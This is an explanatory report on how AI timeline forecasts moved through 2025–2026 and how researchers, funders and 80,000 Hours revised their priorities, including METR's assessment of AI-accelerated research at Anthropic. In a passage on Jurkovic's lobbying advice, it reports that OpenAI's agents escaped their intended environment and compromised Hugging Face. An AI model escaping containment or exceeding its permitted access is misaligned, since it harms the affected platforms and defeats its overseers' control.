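# How a research community should revise its priorities when AI timelines change

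## What are AI timelines, and why would research priorities depend on them?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. A full timeline is a probability distribution over dates, with some chance by 2028, a higher chance by 2035, and some probability left for much later dates or for never. People who work on the risks of advanced AI consult timelines when they choose projects, because a project that needs eight years to have any effect is little help with a problem that arrives in three. But forecasts sometimes shift by years within a few months, and a research group can't rebuild its programme each time. This report asks how much priorities should change when the forecasts do.

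The community facing this question is fairly small. Its technical researchers study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to keep control of systems that don't. Its governance researchers work on laws, company policies and international agreements. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted about 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations on the non-technical side. That side had been growing by roughly 30% a year, so it is presumably larger now. His total for the whole field was about 1,100, according to the Longterm Wiki.

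The community also includes funders. A major one is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. A single grant from it can sustain a whole institution. For example, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. The community also includes organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or labour can do the most good. These organisations rank whole causes, such as AI risk and global poverty, against each other, and some, such as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advise individuals on which cause to join.

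### Reading a distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the research group AI Futures Project, publishes his forecasts as whole probability curves. The philosopher Toby Ord used one as his main example in the March 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. It showed when AI might become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve rose steeply to a peak and then fell slowly in a long tail to the right, a shape statisticians call right-skewed.

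The mode, or single likeliest year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, was 2030. His 80% interval, which runs from the date with a 10% chance to the date with a 90% chance, stretched from 2027 to some time after 2050, so it extended about three years before the median and more than twenty years after it.

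Ord also divided the curve into American presidential terms. The current term, which ends in January 2029, had 28% of the probability, the next term 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

Reducing such a curve to one year loses much of its information. Ord complains that when an expert says "four years", nearly everyone hears "three to five". Something similar happened with *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. While the team was writing it, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" (a burst of progress driven by AI that does AI research) slipped from 2027 to 2028. The team left the story in 2027 because that was still his mode and, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* admits, because changing it would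 have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians, and the same post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, but many news outlets reported it as a prediction for 2027.

The March 2026 curve is useful for its shape, but it no longer reflects Kokotajlo's views. By November, he and his colleagues had moved their forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave essentially the same milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster.

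### Timelines to what?

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster names the milestone, which is the capability or effect expected by then. For example, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do their jobs, so it is hard to believe that the two events are really 69 years apart, and some of the gap must come from the wording. The AI Futures Project notes that the answers also varied widely depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.

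The table lists the milestones that recur in arguments about priorities. The definition of transformative AI comes from Ord's essay, and the other definitions come from the AI Futures Project.

| Milestone | When AI has reached it |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI |
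| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best human experts at almost every cognitive task |
| Superintelligence | AI outdoes the best humans by twice the margin by which they outdo the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Transformative AI | AI is capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress |

A Superhuman AI Researcher differs from an Automated Coder mostly in "research taste", the judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. An AI company that had automated both coding and research taste could let its systems improve their successors, and the later milestones might then follow quickly. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the step from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but in other runs the process stalls until more computing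 power arrives.

The table leaves out "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, because people use the term for almost any of these. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using it, except as a loose name for all of them together. Ord is more accepting of the term. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can point to from the valley but can't say exactly when they have entered. But vague terms make forecasts hard to check. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define that phrase precisely enough to test the prediction against events.

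Transformative AI is the only entry in the table that concerns what happens to the world. Ord prefers it for planning because most plans need to produce results before civilisation changes that much, and he expects serious disruption to those that come to fruition afterwards. His median for it is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. The eight-year gap between his 2038 and Kokotajlo's 2030 doesn't measure a disagreement, because the two men were forecasting different things.

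For some decisions, none of these milestones is quite the right one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other endpoints that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 post on a Coefficient Giving newsletter, proposes that the default endpoint should be the time when people make the most important decisions about AI, which it says is spread over many years. The post uses the example of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. His views imply roughly a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031, but he placed only about 40% of the importance of decisions before the end of 2032, and another 40% after 2036. A person who treated 2031 as a deadline would therefore ignore more than half of what Greenblatt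 thinks is at stake.

Forecasts also depend on assumptions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, and conceded that it had not made this clear before. Such a forecast leaves out the chance of a pause (a halt to frontier AI development) or of pacing (a deliberate slowing of it). It is useful for judging how urgent a pause is, but a doctoral student who wants to know how advanced AI will be when the thesis is done also needs to account for the chance of a slowdown.

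### Lead time

Lead time is the delay between starting a project and its having an effect. It can be a good deal longer than the work itself. Ord reckons about five years for a book, which covers planning it, finding a publisher, writing, waiting for publication, and then a year or more before enough people have read it. Work on AI risk spans a wide range:

- **Advice inside AI companies** can take effect within months. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, counts internal policy work at AI developers among the things that matter even if AI arrives very soon.
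- **Legislation** takes from months to years. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends lobbying for a California law or executive order within 6 to 12 months, but recommends lobbying the federal government on that schedule only if a severe AI incident happens first.
- **A doctorate** takes several years, and most of the benefit comes in the career after it.
- **Founding a field** takes about a decade. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to start a field called "AI governance" and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

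Extra money shortens some of these delays but has little effect on others. A funder can hire more lobbyists, but a movement grows by having each year's recruits bring in the next year's, and Delaney warns that nobody can rush such work at the end.

### What a changed forecast can alter

A change in timelines most directly affects which projects finish in time. Under Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve, a project taking effect in January 2029, at the end of the current presidential term, had a 72% chance of beating the milestone. A project taking four years longer had a 37% chance, and one taking eight years longer had a 24% chance. For work due at the end of 2027, the March curve implied a better than 73% chance of being in time, while the November figures from Lifland and colleagues imply between 35% and 65%, assuming nobody slows development down. Jurkovic took the same November evidence to mean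 that superintelligence was probably less than two years away, and concluded that most non-technical people in AI safety were pursuing plans unlikely to pay off soon enough. Slow projects can still be worth starting if their payoff is large, as Ord argues.

A new forecast can also change how much a finished project matters. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of an arrival date from "leverage", the good that effort would do if AI arrived then. If AI comes soon, few people will have had the chance to work on its risks, so each of them counts for more. If it comes late, today's junior researchers will be senior and better placed to help, though the world may be quite unfamiliar by then. Ord points out that an arrival in 2035 would be nine years away, and that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. Work fitted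 closely to today's companies and politicians would lose much of its value in that time.

Two people with identical timelines can rightly choose different work, because leverage depends on the person as well as the date. Delaney thinks staff at the leading AI companies should focus on very early arrival and high-school students on later arrival, whatever odds they assign to each. The value of some work barely depends on the forecast. According to Delaney, American government policy matters on nearly all timelines.

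A forecast can make the most difference by changing which cause people support. Ord, drawing on an essay by the governance researcher Helen Toner, recalls that "long timelines" used to mean no sign of AGI within thirty years, so any work on controlling it was premature. A donor who believed that had a good reason to give to something else. "Short timelines" meant 10 to 20 years, and people who held them argued for starting at once because preparation might take that long. Many of today's sceptics expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which would once have counted as short timelines. The case for working on AI risk now depends much less on which camp is right, but how large a share of effort it should get, compared with causes whose value hardly depends on AI, is still an open question.

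A great deal of money may soon depend on that share. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, and that charities in fields from global health to animal welfare hope to attract gifts from its newly rich employees. The philosopher Peter Singer called it a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to act on extreme poverty. Many of those employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher.

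## How have the forecasts moved, and how accurate were they?

In 2020 the forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict the answers to public questions, expected the first general AI system around 2070. By early 2025 they expected it around 2030. To meet the Metaculus definition, a single system has to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, and score well on written exams and programming problems. An AI could do all the coding at a software company without being able to build the car, so the Metaculus date is not a forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive.

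Toner observed in 2025 that the meaning of labels such as "long timelines" had shifted along with the forecasts. Someone who has described their timelines as long for a decade may still do so after moving their forecast many years earlier.

### One team's changes of mind

The AI Futures Project tries to publish new forecasts every quarter, so its revisions are easy to follow. The table shows the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

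| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, loosely defined | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | After 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

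Kokotajlo's last revision was larger than the dates alone suggest, because the milestone also changed. In December 2025 he expected an Automated Coder in late 2029. Eleven months later he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build, around late 2027.

The December 2025 move to later dates was smaller than it looked. One reader complained of a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and said they trusted the team somewhat less because of it. But Kokotajlo reminded readers in the comments on the AI Futures Project's December blog post that 2027 was the date in the *AI 2027* story, not the team's median. The rest of the delay came largely from a new mathematical model. One of the forecasters admitted that the model's dates clashed with his intuition and that he was mostly going with the model.

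The later dates also followed an autumn of pessimism about AI. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that he was finishing a video for 80,000 Hours about why timelines were getting longer when the mood reversed. The measured trend had changed much less than the mood. Wiblin's preferred indicator is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining scores on about 40 benchmarks. The index began rising two to three times faster in September 2024 and continued at that pace throughout the period of pessimism.

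By April 2026 the team had moved its Automated Coder dates more than a year earlier. Its forecasting model relied on a measure of task length from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before an AI model fails half the time. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage at 80% reliability, from three human working years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, that second change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

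Other forecasters had the same experience. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best models would reach 24 hours on the task-length measure by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. A month later METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. Despite this uncertainty, Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

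The August 2026 forecasts moved only slightly, though the team thought its methods had improved. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would then take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

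The starting uplift is uncertain, however. METR had measured 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives a forecast of spring 2029, and 4 gives autumn 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ended in April 2030, and Lifland's ended in October 2070.

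### What METR found at Anthropic

Less than three months later, one piece of evidence led all of these forecasters to revise their forecasts. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of eleven weeks' work inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

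The public part of the case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

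METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

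Outsiders can't check most of these judgements. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) inferred that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

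METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, received during or before this period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

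Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than double the research labour. A model's capability depends on training compute and better algorithms. Compute was not growing any faster, so algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra settled on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve.

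Cotra then asked what would happen if the acceleration continued smoothly. About a year of progress had doubled the pace. At the new pace, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and so on. These periods add up to one year, so the simplest extrapolation reaches extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this naive and expects software efficiency to hit a limit eventually, though not soon.

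Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which is about what 80% of a doubling comes to on a multiplicative scale. In August even the most aggressive version of their model had given a chance of less than 4% that AI would have so large an effect by November. They had to decide how much of the model to keep, and they tried several methods of dating a Superhuman AI Researcher:

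- **Extending the recent trend in research taste** gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs.
- **Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them** gave mid-2028.
- **Extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks** gave late 2027.
- **Keeping only the runs of their old model that matched the 1.7 figure** gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a match with their estimate of 1.2 for May.

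All the team's forecasters came to expect this milestone in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They wrote the update in a hurry, warned that it might contain modelling errors, and couldn't confidently explain why the model had gone wrong.

In November they also calculated that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had found events moving only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The findings are compatible because the August figure averages many kinds of prediction, while the November one covers only the acceleration. The acceleration matters most to the forecast because it determines how quickly later progress comes, but METR's range for it is very wide.

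Forecasters outside the team moved in the same direction. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, who put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Shlegeris named the METR report as his main recent evidence and recommended Cotra's account of the modelling, so his forecast does not independently support her forecast or that of Lifland and colleagues.

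### Doubts about the November update

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might accelerate its own development, agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less persuaded that progress will then keep accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence. For that to happen, more capable AI must supply more research labour, that labour must raise total research effort even if computing power for experiments grows no faster, and that effort must improve AI enough to keep the cycle going.

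Davidson thinks the METR report is strong evidence only for the first step. A doubling of the pace without extra compute refutes the economists who thought a shortage of compute would immediately stop such a speed-up, but it doesn't show that the shortage won't limit progress later. He adds that full automation would probably make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway process, and that the world isn't ready for that either.

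Benchmark scores are also hard to translate into predictions about an AI research workforce. In an episode recorded in July, Wiblin pointed out that METR's task-length measure covers fairly tidy software tasks, which are probably what AI does best. The people METR hires for comparison are also new to the code, and an employee who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time on some tasks. A model that succeeds half the time overall will typically fail every time on about a third of the tasks, so a company couldn't use it to replace its staff.

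Epoch AI's staff tried a more direct test on their own jobs. They gave six models eleven realistic tasks from their work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). This was in October, and Epoch doesn't train frontier models, so the result is better evidence about messy office work than about research at Anthropic.

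Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who sees only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models. More recent evidence on public models is inconclusive. On 20 November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, judged that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure.

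Google DeepMind's account of its own progress was quite different from METR's account of Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the lab had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the lab credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

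The following month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit, calling its help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The Arabic version of his Financial Times interview, Morris (2026), is headlined *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves"). A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an internal index, especially from an executive whose company sells the models. But Anthropic and DeepMind may be in different positions. If so, the METR report is good evidence about how soon Anthropic will automate its research, but poor evidence about the industry as a whole.

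### How earlier forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that AI had progressed faster than nearly everyone expected. The largest errors came from the general public and from superforecasters, a small group whose past forecasts of geopolitical events were unusually accurate. AI experts came closer but also expected too little progress.

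| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task-length measure, at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
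| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standard | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

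The researchers' forecast in the last row is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. OpenAI's announcement came within two years of the survey, nearly three decades earlier than the median forecast. Todd did little better on that question, although he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and critics had accused him of believing company hype.

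Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, though they weren't far off. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen would have worked pretty well. He thinks *AI 2027* also did well, although it underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

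Todd explains some of his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend lasted. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about the same progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one in a few steps.

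The same pattern appeared in forecasts of AI's effect on research. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before METR published its report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, so anyone who read that documentation closely had some warning.

Most of Todd's questions concern benchmarks and revenue, and they cover a single period in which progress happened to be fast, so his scores don't show that a forecast of, say, 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher is more likely to be too late than too early. The results were different for the wider economy, where most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

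## What have people and organisations changed when their forecasts moved?

Most people who revise a forecast don't publish a revised plan with it. Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, is an exception. He wrote a list of recommendations in December 2024, moved his forecast from 2027 to 2029 and back to 2027, and then wrote a second list. Comparing the two lists gives some idea of which priorities depended on the date.

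### Two lists for the end of 2027

In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), Jurkovic's median forecast for AGI, defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, was the end of 2027. The paper based its advice on a scenario in which humans would do most of the work at AI companies in 2025 and 2026, the American government would take something close to control of the companies in late 2026, and AI agents would do most of the work from 2027.

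People outside the companies would then have little influence, so he advised readers to join one of the few organisations that would matter, or to become someone its leaders call for advice. He thought anyone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company for the credentials before applying to an AI company should consider applying straight away. He advised researchers who stayed outside to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that a company would use it.

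In February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median forecast to the end of 2029 but kept the recommendations. His predictions for 2025 had been slightly too high, and AI had sped up research and spread through the economy less than he expected. In November he moved the median back to about the end of 2027, mainly because of the METR report, and published new recommendations.

Jurkovic kept his advice when his forecast date moved two years later but replaced it when the date moved two years earlier. The time remaining explains much of the difference. His forecast date was three years away in December 2024, nearly four in February 2026, and about thirteen months in November 2026. The table compares his 2024 recommendations with those in his November post.

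| | December 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Find safe ways to hand AI research over to AI agents | Achieve a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months |
| Non-technical people | Advise company leaders and officials; prepare plans for nationalisation | Press companies to slow down; lobby California, and Washington if there is a severe incident |
| Technical researchers outside the companies | Choose work that a company is likely to use | Measure AI progress, research automation and the use of computing power; investigate incidents and misaligned behaviour |
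| Safety staff inside the companies | Do much of the research that gets used, and shape the plans for automated research | Give outside assessors as much access and staff time as they need |
| Alignment and control research | Central, because AI agents would continue the research | Keep some people on it in case superintelligence comes soon |

The change in the main aim follows fairly directly from the date. The 2024 post already suggested preparing for a pause in case companies couldn't show that their AI agents were safe. Jurkovic had hoped to use the three years to make the handover to AI agents safe. With one year left, he thinks there is a substantial chance that the leading company won't solve alignment in time, and that only a slowdown could then prevent a catastrophe.

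The change in advice to outside researchers is harder to explain by the new forecast. In the 2024 story, they were likely to become irrelevant as AGI approached, so a shorter timeline should have made their work look less promising. But Jurkovic now counts outside assessment among the most promising technical work. The advice more likely changed because outsiders have gained access, as METR did at Anthropic.

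Jurkovic's condition for lobbying Washington reflects politics as well as the speed of AI progress. He would do it only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so he does not expect Washington to act on forecasts alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in that breach, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the platform, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development.

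Some of the apparent change in his forecast may come from a different assumption. He assumed for his November median that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, but he may not have assumed this for his earlier ones. In a comment on the 2024 post, he gave mid-2029 as his median for superintelligence and said it was that late largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war.

He also thinks the stakes are extremely high, so someone less worried could accept his dates but reject his list. In a Thanksgiving letter to his family, he put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity by the end of 2030 at about one in two unless somebody slows it down (reported in Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*).

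Jurkovic says many people mentioned the first post to him, and he thinks it helped them plan their careers. Others objected to the whole approach. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that people working to reduce existential risk put too much of their effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. Jurkovic had accepted in 2024 that there were good bets on AGI arriving later, but he wanted to rate them as less promising than they would look on a 20-year timeline.

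### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI

A person can change plans in a week, but a change by an organisation that has spent years advising people on many causes affects everyone who relied on its old advice.

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours said it was plausible that frontier companies would develop AGI by 2030, and that it would now put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to a world with AGI go safely. Its existing material on other causes would stay online, but roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI. Several company leaders had shortened their forecasts over the preceding winter. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had gone from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to "probably three to five years away" in January.

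The version on the organisation's own site, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), has "within the next decade" where the forum announcement has "by 2030". The rest of the argument is the same, so the decision probably didn't depend on a precise date. Both versions also cite the size of the risks and the small number of people working on them. Those reasons had applied for years, so the forecast is the most likely cause of the decision, even if a forecast of 2034 would have led to the same one.

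Donald Trump also returned to office that winter, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower cost. Both events mattered a great deal to people already working on AI governance, because a new administration was a reason to stop modelling American policy on European regulation, whatever the timeline, and a smaller American lead strengthened the case for an international agreement. But they do little to explain why a careers adviser would choose AI over global health.

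Many readers who cared about other causes were unhappy. One thought the decision might be justified but disliked how little the community had been consulted. Another asked what would happen to the organisation's credibility if AI progress levelled off at a point that was impressive but not revolutionary, and suggested a separate brand for AI careers. The same reader pointed out that people often come to effective altruism through more intuitive causes, such as global health and animal welfare, and might not come at all if they encountered AI first.

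A commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly that it would broaden its focus again if short timelines turned out to be wrong. It might do so, for example, if AI investment fell below a set sum or if models failed to reach a set benchmark by 2030, though the commenter specified neither the sum nor the benchmark. The promise was meant to reassure people working on other causes that an emergency measure would not become permanent by default.

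The staff who replied were conciliatory but did not concede the main point. Binksmith told worried readers that the organisation's definition of impact still included non-human animals, and hoped that an explicit focus on AGI would clarify its views on the most pressing problems. Koehler agreed with one critic that there were some worrying signs of people losing sight of the good they had set out to do. She wanted more research comparing causes, but thought it would always be hard to stay open to changing course while focusing enough on the current one to succeed.

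80,000 Hours kept to the decision through the pessimistic autumn of 2025. By September 2026, the main menu on its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* had a separate section for AI careers. Its list of core problems still included factory farming, global health and climate change, below loss of control, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics and great power conflict. So the organisation narrowed what it promotes much more than what it considers important.

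80,000 Hours has since started to also address people who can't change jobs. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) suggests seven projects for members of the public who can't work on AI risk full time. Wiblin notes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. If it were, he thinks, the public could have more effect than the AI companies. That argument would hold for an arrival date of either 2027 or 2035, though an earlier date makes it more urgent.

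### A funder's four questions

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began studying timelines well before the recent changes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes the funder's Worldview Investigations team. The funder was setting up the team when he joined in 2019, and he later led it. Its job was to examine the beliefs that determined how the funder ranked causes, especially beliefs about AI. An early summary of the hypotheses about AI was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

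Only the first of these is about timelines. It led to Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. The other three concern how quickly AI would improve once it became powerful, how much it would change the world, and how dangerous it would be. A funder could keep the same timeline forecast for years and still have good reason to move its money, for example if experiments showed that dangerous behaviour was easier to prevent than it had thought.

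Carlsmith's move shows that a career decision can depend only loosely on a forecast date. He left that same autumn, when the mood was pessimistic, to help Anthropic design Claude's character.

Changes in a funder's budget also make it harder to tell whether its forecasts have moved. Stan reported that much of the new money AI safety groups expect depends on AI companies going public. A rise in grants in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that funders had shortened their timelines. A shift in preference from five-year projects to one-year projects while budgets stayed flat would be better evidence.

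### MIRI turns to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, has changed its work more than 80,000 Hours has. For most of its history it studied the mathematical foundations of alignment, but its January 2024 strategy update put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

MIRI gave two reasons. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it had found officials and the public much more willing to listen after the release of ChatGPT. The first reason depends as much on how long alignment would take as on AI timelines. MIRI had already concluded in 2020 that its main new line of research had largely failed. If an organisation thinks a problem needs many decades, moving the deadline from 2045 to 2030 makes little difference to its plans. The second reason is about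 political opportunity and would apply on almost any timeline.

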